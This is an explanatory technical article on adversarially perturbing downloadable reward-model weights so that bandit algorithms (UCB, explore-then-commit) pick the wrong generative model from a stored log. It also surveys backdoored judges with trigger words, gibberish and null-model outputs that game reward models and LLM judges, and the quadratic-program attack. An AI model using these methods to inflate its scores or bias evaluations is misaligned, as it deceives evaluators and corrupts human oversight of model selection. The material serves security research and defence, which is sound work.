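# Adversarial manipulation of reward models used in offline evaluation of generative models

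## How a bandit algorithm picks the best generative model from stored outputs

A generative model is a program that produces images, text or other media on request. One way to choose among several is to collect outputs from each and score them with a reward model, a trained function that takes an output and returns a number meant to track something like how attractive an image is or how well it fits its prompt. A bandit algorithm can reduce the number of outputs that need a score by using the scores so far to decide which candidate to sample next. However, many reward models are public files that anyone can download, alter and upload again, and an altered one can make the wrong candidate win. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-Dimensional Offline Bandits* (Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) analyses this attack for the case where all the outputs are stored before the comparison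 starts.

### The cost of scoring everything

The obvious way to find the best of several models is to run all of them on every test item and compare their average scores. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (Zhou, Belardi and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for two such comparisons. Evaluating the 153 language models listed in May 2024 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, costs almost $800 in fees for the proprietary models and for grading by the language model GPT-4-turbo alone. Trying 205 prompts for the small open model Mistral-7B on 784 school mathematics questions takes 78 GPU hours.

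Models that work through a task in many steps cost far more to evaluate. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) cites costs of up to $2,829 for a single evaluation on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and about $40,000 for nine models on nine benchmarks.

Splitting the scoring budget evenly across models wastes much of it on unneeded precision. A handful of outputs is enough to rule out a model that is much worse than the best, but telling apart two models of nearly equal quality may take hundreds of outputs from each. The number of scores needed to discard a candidate is roughly proportional to one over the square of its gap to the best, so halving the gap quadruples the number of scores needed.

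### Arms, pulls and the UCB score

The mathematics of an uneven split comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines, called arms, with unknown payouts. In model comparison, each arm is a candidate model, and pulling it means scoring one of its outputs. The horizon, T, is the total number of pulls in a run, and K is the number of arms. The algorithm keeps a running mean for each arm, which is the average score over its pulls so far.

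Always pulling the arm with the highest running mean sounds sensible, but it can go badly wrong. If a good arm's first output happens to score poorly, that arm may never get a second pull. The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) guards against this with a bonus for arms that the run has sampled little. It first pulls every arm once. After that, when the run has made t pulls in total and N of them went to a given arm, that arm's UCB score is

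running mean + √(2 log t / N)

where log is the natural logarithm. The next pull goes to the arm with the highest UCB score. The bonus shrinks each time an arm gets a pull, and for a neglected arm it creeps upward as t grows.

Some invented numbers show the rule at work. Suppose three models have stored outputs, and the reward model gives the first three outputs of each these scores, in order:

- Model A: 3.0, 2.0, 2.6
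- Model B: 2.4, 2.8, 3.0
- Model C: 1.0, 1.4, 1.2

Over three outputs, B has the highest mean, 2.73 against 2.53 for A, but A has the better first output. In its first three pulls, the algorithm tries A, B and C once each. Every arm then has N = 1 and a bonus of √(2 log 3), about 1.48, so A leads with 3.0 + 1.48 = 4.48 and gets pull 4, which returns 2.0. A's mean drops to 2.5 and its bonus to 1.18, while B, still with only one pull, has a bonus of 1.67 and moves ahead.

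| Pull | UCB score, A | UCB score, B | UCB score, C | Arm pulled | Score returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.48 | 3.88 | 2.48 | A | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.68 | 4.07 | 2.67 | B | 2.8 |
| 6 | 3.77 | 3.87 | 2.79 | B | 3.0 |
| 7 | 3.84 | 3.83 | 2.89 | A | 2.6 |

Before pull 8, the scores including the bonus are 3.67 for A and 3.87 for B, so the algorithm picks B next. Without the bonus, it would have wrongly stayed with A after pull 4, because A's mean was 2.5 and B's single score was 2.4. A's third output would then have kept A ahead.

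At pull 7, the algorithm picks A over B by a margin of about 0.01. If B's mean had been 0.02 higher, the algorithm would have picked B, and the rest of the run would have started from different counts. If the means of A and B stayed the same after pull 7, the margin at pull 12 would be about 0.001. C is far behind and would not be picked a second time until pull 22.

Such rules are usually judged by their regret, the total score lost by not pulling the best arm every time. Over T pulls, UCB's regret grows only in proportion to log T, which is the best possible rate up to constants.

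Explore-then-commit (ETC) is simpler. It pulls every arm m times, compares the running means once, and gives the remaining pulls to the arm with the best mean. On the scores above, it would commit to A with m = 1 and to B with m = 2, where the means are 2.5 and 2.6. Hosseini and colleagues set m to 5 in runs of 100 pulls, so with three arms ETC chooses an arm after 15 pulls and gives it the other 85.

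For each pull, epsilon-greedy picks a random arm with probability ε and otherwise picks the arm with the highest running mean. Hosseini and colleagues start ε at 0.1 and decay it to a minimum of 0.01, so the run explores more at the beginning. Because of the random draws, two epsilon-greedy runs on the same outputs can differ, while UCB and ETC runs repeat exactly, apart from ties.

### Versions for image generators and language models

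Textbook UCB assumes that each pull returns a number and that the best arm is the one with the highest average. Common measures for image generators do not fit this, because they apply to a whole collection of images. The best known is the Fréchet distance. A pretrained network turns every image into a vector of features, and the distance compares the generated vectors with those of real images through their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

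‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + Tr[Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_g Σ_r)^½]

Here g marks generated images, r marks real ones, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better. Small samples give unreliable estimates, so evaluators typically generate 10,000 to 50,000 images per model.

Hu, Leung and Farnia (2025), in *A Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to Online Selection and Evaluation of Generative Models*, calculated how much an estimate from n images can differ from the true distance, and used that possible error as the bonus. Their algorithm, FD-UCB, subtracts the bonus from the estimated distance and takes the next batch from the model with the lowest result. In tests on standard image datasets, it ran for 1,000 steps of five images each, or 5,000 images across all candidates. It did better than a greedy rule and converged on the best model much faster than UCB with a cruder bonus that ignored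 the data.

For language models, Zhou and colleagues adapted an existing rule called UCB-E. It replaces the bonus with √(a/N), where a is a constant, because the aim is to name the best arm when a fixed budget runs out and the scores collected on the way do not matter. Each pull runs the selected model or prompt on a random test item that it has not yet faced. With a suitable a, the probability of naming the right arm is at least

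1 − 2TK · exp(−(T − K) / (18 H₁))

where H₁ adds up one over the squared gap for every arm except the best. The formula is useful for its shape: many near-equals make H₁ large and the search slow. As a promise it is very loose. For the 153 AlpacaEval models H₁ is 4,462, and with that value the bound guarantees nothing even for someone who scores every model on every item.

The experimental results are far better than the bound guarantees. On those 153 models, UCB-E reliably found the winner after evaluating 8% of all model-item pairs, while non-adaptive methods needed 80–90%. The hardest set was the 205 mathematics prompts, where H₁ is 107,445 and finding the best prompt with certainty took more than 20% of the pairs.

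Models tend to succeed and fail on the same items, so an algorithm can save more of the budget by guessing many of the missing scores. A second algorithm by Zhou and colleagues did this and saved roughly another ten percentage points of the budget on the harder sets. But the guesses can be biased. PULSE, an algorithm by Tolochinsky and colleagues, compares each new real score with the guess for it and uses the error to correct the estimate, weighting the error so that the guesses don't shift a model's estimated accuracy on average. PULSE needed up to 46% fewer model calls than UCB-E to identify the best model in 95% of runs. A variant that used the guesses without correcting them came last throughout, behind UCB-E, which makes no guesses.

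Human raters cost even more. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer et al., 2026) used about 290,000 human ratings from the WMT machine translation competitions of 2023 to 2025 to simulate different ways of spending a smaller budget. It scored each method with a rank correlation that weights errors near the top of the ranking most heavily. An even split reached 0.924, UCB 0.943 and epsilon-greedy 0.947. The best simple rule, which sampled each system with probability proportional to one over its current rank, reached 0.951. The adaptive rules differed less from each other than from the even split. WMT used dynamic sampling live in its 2026 competition.

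Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2026), in *Mixture-Greedy for Online Generative Model Selection*, found that dropping the UCB bonus speeds up convergence when the goal is a blend of several generators. Measures that reward diversity can favor a blend over any single model. On a dataset of faces, a blend reached a Fréchet distance of 155.13, compared with 164.13 for the best single generator. The search for a good blend tends to keep every generator in use, so it explores without the bonus. When the goal is to pick one winner, however, a greedy rule can settle on the wrong arm early and never recover, as Dibaei Nia and Farnia acknowledge. This would have happened with model A above.

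Few of these studies use anything like a reward model. FD-UCB and the mixture work compare whole distributions of images, using features from a trained network that does not grade individual outputs. Tolochinsky and colleagues count right and wrong answers, and Zouhar and colleagues rely on people. Zhou and colleagues check answers to mathematics and physical reasoning questions against a key, but on AlpacaEval they use GPT-4-turbo as a judge to grade outputs, which is the closest any of these studies comes to a reward model. GPT-4-turbo was the clear winner when it was also a candidate, and Zhou and colleagues added a second version of the test that left it out of the candidates.

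Among these authors, only Hosseini and colleagues run a bandit on downloaded reward models. They use ImageReward, which scores how well an image matches its prompt, and the LAION aesthetic predictor, which scores how good the image looks.

### Running the algorithm on a log

The word "offline" has two meanings in this literature. Hu and colleagues use it for generating a full batch from every model and scoring all of it, in contrast to online evaluation, which samples adaptively. Hosseini and colleagues use it for running a bandit algorithm, which still samples adaptively, on a log, which is a stored set of outputs from all the candidates, fixed before the run begins. The rest of this discussion uses the second meaning and calls it offline bandit evaluation. By that definition, even the "online" experiments of Hu and colleagues were offline, because they drew their generated images from a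 public repository. Dibaei Nia and Farnia used images from the same source, and the translation study replayed stored ratings.

The main image log of Hosseini and colleagues covers five generators: Kandinsky 3, Openjourney and three versions of Stable Diffusion. Each generator produced 100 images for each of 30 prompts, using random seeds 1 to 100, for a total of 15,000 images. The n-th pull of an arm returns its n-th stored image, so a run of 100 pulls cannot exhaust any arm.

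Storing all the outputs in advance removes part of the original reason for using a bandit, because the algorithm can then save only on scoring. That still saves money with human raters or a paid judge. With a reward model on one's own machine it may save very little, and one could score all 15,000 images and compare averages. A better reason to keep a log of outputs is that practitioners can reuse it to compare UCB, ETC and epsilon-greedy, or to tune their settings, without generating anything new. Hosseini and colleagues note that even without an attacker, someone who tries many metrics and settings on one log can end up fitting the choice to the peculiarities of the reward model.

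With a log, anyone who has the outputs, the reward model and the UCB rule can also compute every pull in advance, as in the example with three models. In a live comparison, nobody knows what the next output will be.

The order of the log also matters. When Zouhar and colleagues sorted the test items from easy to hard instead of shuffling them, the correlation for rank-weighted sampling fell from 0.951 to 0.849, below the 0.873 of an even split. The running means of rarely and often sampled systems then came from items of different difficulty, so comparing them was no longer fair.

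Off-policy evaluation also works from logs, but it solves a different problem. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as which article a news site shows a visitor. Off-policy evaluation uses data logged under one policy to estimate how well another would have done. The log records the visitor's reaction only to the article shown, so the analyst has to reweight the data or model the missing reactions. A log of generated outputs has no such gaps because it holds outputs from every arm. Whichever arm the algorithm picks, the next output is there to score, so the replay is exact. PULSE is closer to the off-policy case because its table lacks scores for the model-item pairs that nobody has yet paid to run. Tolochinsky and colleagues fill these gaps with doubly robust estimation, which off-policy researchers also use.

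## What the attacker can change, know and want

Anyone who has the log can privately test an altered reward model to see which candidate would win. Hosseini and colleagues' attack relies on this. In security research, a threat model describes what an attacker can do, knows and wants. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses much the same categories to classify attacks on machine learning.

In this threat model, the attacker can read the log and change the reward model's weights, which are the numbers used to turn an output's features into a score. The attacker has no other access, so they cannot edit, add or remove stored outputs or interfere with the bandit algorithm.

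The simplest case is a linear reward model, which describes each output by a vector x of d features and computes its score as a weighted sum, w · x. The attacker adds a perturbation vector δ to the weights, so the evaluator computes (w + δ) · x instead. For a neural network, δ can have one entry for every weight. In tests on public image reward models, however, Hosseini and colleagues altered only a small subset of each model's weights.

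### The order of events

The attack depends on five things happening in this order:

1. Someone generates outputs from every candidate and stores them.
2. The attacker gets hold of the log and calculates a perturbation that changes the result on it.
3. The attacker publishes the altered weights where the evaluator will look for a reward model.
4. The evaluator downloads them, taking them for the ordinary version.
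5. The evaluator runs the bandit algorithm on the log from step 1.

The attacker has to act after someone stores the outputs and before the evaluator downloads the reward model. An evaluator who downloaded the model before step 3 has a clean copy, and one who generates new outputs after step 3 runs the algorithm on data the attacker did not see when choosing the perturbation. There may be no gap to exploit if a team picks its reward model before generating images, but the gap is long if the team scores an old log with a newly downloaded reward model.

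Hosseini and colleagues argue that their setting is more realistic than earlier attacks on bandits, which require the attacker to be active inside the evaluator's private server during the run. That seems right when the log is public. If the log is private, the attacker may have to break into the same server to read it. Hosseini and colleagues assume the attacker has access to the log.

### What the attacker has to know

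To calculate the perturbation, the attacker needs the original weights, the bandit algorithm, the horizon, and the stored outputs in their exact order.

The attacker can easily get the weights, since the attack concerns reward models that anyone can download. The algorithm is harder to find out but not very hard to guess, because there are only a few standard ones. The attacker also needs its settings, such as the number of pulls per arm before ETC commits. Epsilon-greedy adds a difficulty because some of its pulls are random. The attack of Hosseini and colleagues leaves those pulls unchanged and acts only when the algorithm chooses the arm with the highest running mean. An attacker who has to fix the weights before the run would therefore need to know, or guess, which pulls will be random.

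An attacker who is unsure of the horizon can assume a long run, because UCB's bonus depends on the number of pulls so far and not on when the run will end. A perturbation that keeps UCB from choosing the best arm for 1,000 pulls also does so for the first 100. Assuming a longer run makes the calculation longer and requires a perturbation that is at least as large.

The most demanding assumption is that the attacker knows the log, including its order. In the earlier example with three models, swapping model A's second and third outputs changes pull 6 from B to A. An attacker who had the right outputs in the wrong order would therefore calculate the attack for a different run. Hosseini and colleagues propose a defence that uses this by shuffling part of the log before the run.

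Some logs are easy to get, such as the public images that Hu and colleagues used. The main image log of Hosseini and colleagues comes from openly available generators, public benchmark prompts and known random seeds, so anyone who learned the prompts and generation settings could probably recreate most of it. An outsider can get much less of this material when a company compares unreleased models on its own prompts.

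*Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) assumes a similarly well-informed attacker, who sees the clean log and knows the algorithm and the horizon. The bandit starts from a log but then collects genuine new rewards, which the attacker cannot know in advance, so the attack is guaranteed to succeed only with high probability. In offline bandit evaluation, by contrast, the attacker can check the result before publishing anything.

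### Four points of attack

Changing the weights is one of several ways to bias a comparison. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) studies an attacker who alters recorded rewards. Its example is a news site that collects clicks during the day and updates its recommendation algorithm at night, which gives an attacker time to change the stored clicks before the update. In *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker corrupts the data used to train a judge. The attack in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) leaves the reward model unchanged and searches for bad outputs that the model scores highly.

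| What the attacker changes | Access needed | When | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the reward model | Read the log; get altered weights to the evaluator | After the outputs are in the log, before the evaluator downloads the weights | Hosseini and colleagues |
| Recorded rewards | Read and write the stored scores | After scoring, before the algorithm learns from the scores | Liu and Shroff |
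| Training data of the evaluator | Plant or label training examples; control a candidate | Before the judge's training ends | Tong and colleagues |
| A candidate's own outputs | Control a candidate; get scores from the reward model | Before the outputs go into the log | Bukharin and colleagues |

Hosseini and colleagues' log contains outputs but no scores, so an attack on recorded rewards would apply only if the evaluator had scored the outputs beforehand and saved the scores.

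The boundary between weights and training data is less sharp than it looks in the table. Tong and colleagues describe three levels of access. Someone who posts text on websites, hoping it will end up in a training set, controls only the inputs. A malicious annotator also controls the labels. At the highest level, the attacker controls the whole training set and can upload a trained judge to a public repository, which is the route Hosseini and colleagues consider.

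Tong and colleagues train the judge to give the highest score to any text containing a trigger, such as a rare word, and train their own candidate to always produce that trigger. This attacker does not need the log, because the trigger works on outputs that do not exist yet. The attacker of Hosseini and colleagues needs the log but no control over any candidate, so this attacker could be an outsider to the comparison.

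*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, defines a judge's verdict as a function of its weights, the outputs to grade, and a context that can include instructions, criteria and worked examples. An attacker who can edit that context may also be able to change the verdicts without touching the weights. A reward model that only returns a number for an output usually has no such instructions to edit.

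### Attacks through a candidate's own outputs

The developer of a candidate model always controls its outputs, so this attack needs the least special access. Bukharin and colleagues wanted examples of bad answers with high scores to help make reward models more robust. To find them, they trained a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of whatever earns a reward.

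The reward had two cases. If an answer scored above the average that ordinary answers to the same prompt get from the target reward model, the language model received

target's score − λ × second reward model's score

with λ set to between 8 and 12. Otherwise it received the target's score minus 25. The large λ pushes the language model towards answers that the second reward model strongly dislikes, on the theory that two reward models rarely disagree so much about a good answer. Both parts turned out to matter. In a simulated setting, the attack succeeded on 93% of training prompts. That fell to 16% when the two reward models had equal weight, and to zero without the threshold on the target's score.

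Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark. An attack counted as successful if the reward model preferred the adversarial answer to an ordinary one while a human annotator preferred the ordinary one. The attack succeeded in 100% of cases against Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% against Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% against Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. These figures are based on 50 samples per method. Swapping words for synonyms, an older way of attacking language classifiers, succeeded in 13–20% of cases.

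The reward models had different weaknesses. The Skywork model rewarded answers that just repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron could give a high score to long text with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B could do the same for text without punctuation. Attacks on one model worked weakly or not at all on others, so a developer who wanted to cheat this way would have to know which reward model the evaluator would use.

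*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the text be readable. A language model writes an answer, a fixed table replaces each token (a word or piece of a word) with another, and the reward model scores the resulting nonsense. The attack's only feedback is that score, and it uses neither a second reward model nor the target's weights.

The reward model tested was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. Reference answers by GPT-5 scored 17.5 on average. The gibberish scored 43.8 with the better of two replacement tables, and all 800 samples scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Random tokens averaged −3.4, so the reward model gives high scores only to particular kinds of nonsense, which training can find.

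Judges have similar weaknesses. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model" that gives the same reply to every instruction. Merely persuasive replies won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. A reply built to confuse the judge about which text belonged to which answer reached a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model at the time. The attacker could query the judge but could not see its weights or the test instructions, and tuned the reply on a different, public set of instructions.

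None of these studies ran a bandit, but a candidate that gets an inflated score on nearly every output would win under any sensible bandit algorithm, with the log in any order. It would win even if the reward model had not been altered. However, a person who read a few of the winner's outputs in the log would notice that they are gibberish. Altering the reward model's weights avoids this risk for the attacker because it doesn't change the outputs.

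### What the attacker may want

Hosseini and colleagues define the attacker's objectives through UCB scores. The most ambitious is to force a complete sequence of pulls that the attacker picks in advance. With K arms and T pulls, the first K pulls are fixed. At each of the other T − K pulls, the chosen arm's UCB score must exceed those of the K − 1 other arms, which gives (T − K)(K − 1) inequalities. With five candidates as arms and 100 pulls, that is 95 × 4 = 380 inequalities.

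A weaker objective is to keep the best arm from being pulled after its first try. It is enough for some other arm to beat the best one at each step, so there are only T − K inequalities, or 95 in the same example. Hosseini and colleagues choose the other arm by rotating through the inferior ones. With three or more arms, this is slightly imprecise because the inequalities assume that the algorithm follows the rotation but do not guarantee it. If the algorithm pulls a different inferior arm, the later counts and running means will differ from those in the calculation.

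Someone with a stake in the result would naturally want one chosen model to win. Neither objective quite matches this aim. A model's developer has no reason to care which arm the algorithm pulls at a particular step, and gains nothing from displacing the best model if a third model takes its place.

People who manipulate rankings elsewhere also tend to promote their own entry rather than attack others. Zeng and colleagues cite Amazon sellers who refund purchases in return for five-star reviews, noting that a favorable review helps a product against all its competitors, while a bad review of a competitor hurts only one of them. For language models, Zheng and colleagues suggest that the motive is the publicity from a high win rate. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) considers a worse motive, where the attacker has hidden something harmful in a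 model and wants a high rank so that more people download it.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, defines the attacker's aim as moving one model up or down by a given number of places, not necessarily to first place. But second place is worth little in a bandit that looks for a single winner, so the attacker's aim here is to win.

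How many inequalities this takes depends on the algorithm. Under ETC, the chosen arm has to beat K − 1 others in one comparison of means. With two arms, that is a single inequality. In the earlier example with two pulls each, B beat A by 2.6 to 2.5. If the reward model is linear, and x̄_A and x̄_B are the average feature vectors of those outputs, A wins as soon as

δ · (x̄_A − x̄_B) > 0.1

Hosseini and colleagues describe the attack on explore-then-commit (ETC) as having one constraint for any number of arms, that the target's mean exceeds the best arm's. This constraint is enough to stop the best arm from winning. To guarantee that the target wins against three or more arms, the attacker must also add constraints for the other arms, because changing the weights moves every arm's mean.

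UCB gives neglected arms a bonus, so the chosen model would need a large lead to get every pull after the first round. With five arms, its running mean would have to be about 2.7 points ahead by pull 100, whereas any lead is enough under ETC. The attack requires less manipulation if it lets the other arms have some pulls and only ensures that the chosen model comes out ahead.

Hosseini and colleagues changed which model won on real images by altering the weights of the LAION aesthetic predictor. With the original weights, UCB settled on Stable Diffusion 3, and with the altered weights it settled on Openjourney. However, their method only blocks the best arm. Whenever that arm is about to be pulled, it adds an inequality that lifts the runner-up above it. The example therefore shows that an attacker can change which model wins, but not that the attacker can choose the new winner in advance.

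### What a small perturbation means

Many different perturbations can satisfy the same inequalities. Hosseini and colleagues look for the one with the smallest norm, which is the length of the vector δ:

‖δ‖ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

They treat this length as the "cost" of the attack. They borrow the term from work on altered rewards, where Liu and Shroff measure cost by the length of the vector of changes, reasoning that small changes are harder to detect. Zeng and colleagues instead count fake records, because each fake interaction takes some effort to produce. An attacker who changes weights can upload a heavily altered file as easily as a slightly altered one, so the length is useful only as a rough measure of how far the new reward model is from the old one.

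The length of a perturbation to a reward model's weights is meaningful only relative to the length of the original weights. A perturbation of length 0.3 is small if the original weights have length 30, and large if they have length 0.5. Length is also a poor guide to how much individual scores change. Suppose a linear reward model has 10,000 weights and the attacker shifts each of them by 0.001. The perturbation has length 0.1, the same as changing a single weight by 0.1. But if every feature of some output equals 1 or −1 and each shift has the same sign as its feature, that output's score rises by 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 points.

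Hosseini and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible, a term from research on altered images, where it means that a person sees no difference in the picture. Nobody looks at weights this way, and the bandit algorithm receives only scores. To support the claim, they plot the perturbation in three dimensions and show that it is not simply the original weight vector reversed. This rules out one crude kind of attack, but it does not test whether any detector would find the change. The inequalities also do not limit how the scores of outputs outside the log shift, so an evaluator who tried the reward model on other images might notice something odd.

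A file comparison would catch the change immediately. In the example above, all 10,000 weights differ from the original, and one altered weight would be enough. The evaluator can compare cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the files, instead of checking every number. According to Barker's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)*, any change to the input, however small its norm, will "with a very high probability" produce a different fingerprint. But the evaluator needs a trusted copy or fingerprint of the original, and someone downloading the reward model for the first time may have neither.

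## Mathematical analysis: when a small change of weights is enough

A small change to the reward model's weights can change which arm wins when the model has many more features than the bandit algorithm has outputs to score. Averages over a few outputs are noisy, and with enough features the attacker can nearly always find a change of weights that makes this noise favor the wrong arm. Such a change works on the stored outputs but has almost no effect on new ones.

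### A worked case with two arms

The effect appears even with explore-then-commit (ETC), two arms and a linear reward model. The calculation below is not from any of the papers, but its assumptions resemble those in the proofs of Hosseini and colleagues.

Suppose the weight vector w has length 1. The outputs of arms 1 and 2 have average feature vectors μ₁ and μ₂, which also have length 1 and are orthogonal, so μ₁ · μ₂ = 0. Arm 1 is better, with an average score of w · μ₁ = 1, compared with w · μ₂ = 0 for arm 2. In each arm, the d features vary independently around their averages with variance 1, so the covariance matrix is the identity.

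Let m be the number of outputs that ETC scores from each arm, and let D be the average feature vector of arm 2's outputs minus that of arm 1's. Arm 2 wins if (w + δ) · D > 0. Since arm 1 is typically one point ahead, w · D is about −1, and the attacker needs

δ · D > 1

A perturbation of a given length has the largest effect when it points in the same direction as D. The shortest perturbation that works is therefore D/‖D‖², plus a tiny margin. Its length is 1/‖D‖, so the attack needs a smaller change of weights when D is longer.

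D consists of a real difference and noise. The real difference, μ₂ − μ₁, contributes 2 to the squared length of D. Each of the two averages also has a sampling variance of 1/m in every feature, so their difference has a variance of 2/m, and over d features this adds up to 2d/m. The smallest perturbation thus has a length of about

1 / √(2 + 2d/m)

The attack's effect on fresh data depends on how far the perturbation δ shifts the true gap between the arms, which is 1 before the attack. The shift is δ · (μ₂ − μ₁), or about 1/(1 + d/m).

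| Outputs per arm (m) | Features (d) | Length of smallest perturbation | Shift in the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.016 | 0.0005 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| unlimited | any | 0.71 | 1 |

With five outputs per arm and 1,000 features, the squared length of D is about 402, and 400 of that is noise, so a perturbation in the direction of D mostly reflects noise specific to those ten outputs. It raises the score of each of arm 2's five outputs by about half a point and lowers each of arm 1's by the same amount, which closes the one-point gap. The score of a fresh output changes by about 0.05, up or down roughly at random. An evaluator who generated new outputs and scored them with the altered reward model would still find arm 1 ahead, by 0.995 points on average instead of 1.

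So the small perturbation fits noise in the log and does not give the reward model a general preference for arm 2. With more outputs, the attacker needs a larger perturbation and has to rely more on reducing arm 1's real advantage. At m = 500, the perturbation has to be eight times as long as at m = 5, and it closes a third of the true gap. With unlimited data there is no noise left to exploit, so the attacker has to remove arm 1's real advantage. Hosseini and colleagues explain their results similarly, saying that the estimates are unstable and easy to manipulate when each arm has far fewer observations than there are features.

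The number of features matters only to the extent that they vary independently. If 1,000 features varied in only ten independent directions, the row for d = 10 would apply. Features from a real network are usually correlated, so using the total number of features as d probably makes the attack look easier than it is.

### Why random changes do little

Accidental changes of weights, such as rounding errors, almost never flip the result, even when a deliberately chosen change of the same tiny size can. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given one, so an accidental change barely moves the weights in the direction that would flip the result.

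For a random δ, the typical size of δ · D is ‖δ‖ ‖D‖ / √d. A random perturbation with the same norm as the smallest successful attack therefore moves the gap by about 1/√d points. At d = 1,000 this is 0.03 points, while the attacker needs to move the gap by 1 point. Half the time, the random perturbation moves the gap in the wrong direction.

Random noise would need to be √1,000, or about 32, times as long as the attack to typically move the gap by one point. Its length would then be 1.6, more than the length of w, and arm 2 would still win only about one run in five. Even with no perturbation, arm 2 wins about 6% of the time, because with five outputs per arm the comparison is sometimes wrong by chance. In Hosseini and colleagues' test with random noise, longer noise vectors barely changed the success rate, which is consistent with this analysis.

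### The quadratic program for UCB

UCB compares arms before every pull after the first round, and each comparison includes the bonus. Let x̄ᵢ(n) be the average feature vector of the first n stored outputs of arm i. Suppose that after t pulls the attacker wants the algorithm to choose arm a over arm j, and that these arms have had Nₐ and Nⱼ pulls. This requires

(w + δ) · x̄ₐ(Nₐ) + √(2 log t / Nₐ) > (w + δ) · x̄ⱼ(Nⱼ) + √(2 log t / Nⱼ)

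Moving everything known to the right-hand side leaves

δ · D > R

where

- D = x̄ₐ(Nₐ) − x̄ⱼ(Nⱼ)
- R = √(2 log t) · (1/√Nⱼ − 1/√Nₐ) − w · D

This is the same kind of inequality as in the ETC example, except that R now includes the difference in bonuses. At pull 5 of the earlier example with models A, B and C, A had a mean of 2.5 from two outputs and B had a single score of 2.4. To give that pull to A instead of B, the attacker would need

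R = √(2 log 4) · (1 − 1/√2) − 0.1 ≈ 0.39

which is the margin by which B's UCB score was ahead.

If the attacker plans the whole sequence of pulls in advance, every count is fixed, so D and R are known before the attacker looks for δ. The attacker then only has to minimise ‖δ‖² subject to inequalities of the form δ · D > R. Theorem 3.1 of Hosseini and colleagues establishes this for linear reward models. Because the objective is a squared length and the constraints are linear, the problem is a convex quadratic program.

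Each inequality divides the space of possible perturbations along a flat boundary and rules out one side. The attacker wants the point nearest to the origin in the region that remains. That region is convex, so a standard solver will find the nearest point or show that the region is empty. A region that excludes its boundary may have no nearest point, so Hosseini and colleagues require a margin of 0.000001.

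The time to solve the program depends mostly on the number of inequalities, n. With d features, Hosseini and colleagues estimate that solving it takes roughly n³ + dn² operations. For three arms and 100 pulls, n is 194, and with 1,000 features the total is about 45 million operations, which an ordinary computer finishes almost at once. For five arms and 10,000 pulls, n is 39,980, and the n³ term alone is about 64 trillion operations.

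Liu and Shroff had earlier derived a similar program for an attacker who edits recorded rewards. In their setting the pulls have already happened, and the attacker only wants the algorithm to choose the target next, which takes K − 1 inequalities. They also proved that their program has a solution for any logged rewards. The proof is short because the attacker can edit each reward separately, and so can lower the rewards of the other arms until their means are below the target's, whatever the target's mean is.

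An attacker who changes weights doesn't automatically have this freedom, because one perturbation changes all the scores at once. For example, if two arms' first outputs had identical features, no perturbation could make their scores differ. The program may therefore not have a solution, a question Hosseini and colleagues address in Theorem 3.3.

### Adding a constraint only when the best arm would win

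The Online Score-Aware (OSA) method of Hosseini and colleagues, which only blocks the best arm, avoids most of the inequalities. The attacker simulates the run on the log, starting with no perturbation, and checks before each pull which arm has the highest UCB score. If that arm is an inferior one, the simulation continues. If it is the best arm, the attacker adds one inequality requiring the runner-up to score higher than the best arm at this step, then solves the program again with all the inequalities collected so far.

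In simulations with three and five arms, the number of inequalities grew roughly as log T for horizons T from 10 to 100,000, but Hosseini and colleagues do not prove this growth rate.

A rough calculation suggests why so few are enough. If the attack works from the end of the first round, the best arm's running mean is a single score, so the attacker mainly has to make that one output look bad. Under the assumptions of the ETC example, with a third arm that also averages 0 and a run of 100 pulls, the best arm's bonus is about 3.0 by the end. Each of the other two arms has had about 49 pulls by then, and its bonus is 0.4. The best arm's first output would normally score about 1, so the attacker has to lower it by about 3.6 points (1 + 3.0 − 0.4).

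With 1,000 features, that output's feature vector has a length of about √1,000, so lowering its score by 3.6 points takes a perturbation of length 3.6/√1,000, or 0.11. Extending the run to 100,000 pulls raises the bonus of an arm with one pull only from 3.0 to 4.8, so little correction is needed after the early pulls. The attack again has almost no effect on fresh data, where the best arm's new outputs would lose 0.004 points on average.

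OSA's weakness is that it simulates the run with a series of perturbations, while the attacker can publish only one. Suppose model A gets pull 20 in the simulation, and the attacker adds another inequality at pull 60. The new perturbation changes all the scores, including those before pull 20. If an inferior arm was ahead at pull 20, there is no inequality for that step, so nothing guarantees that A still gets the pull. If another arm gets it, the later counts change, and the inequality from pull 60 refers to a comparison that no longer takes place. The margins can be very small, as at pull 7 of the three-model example.

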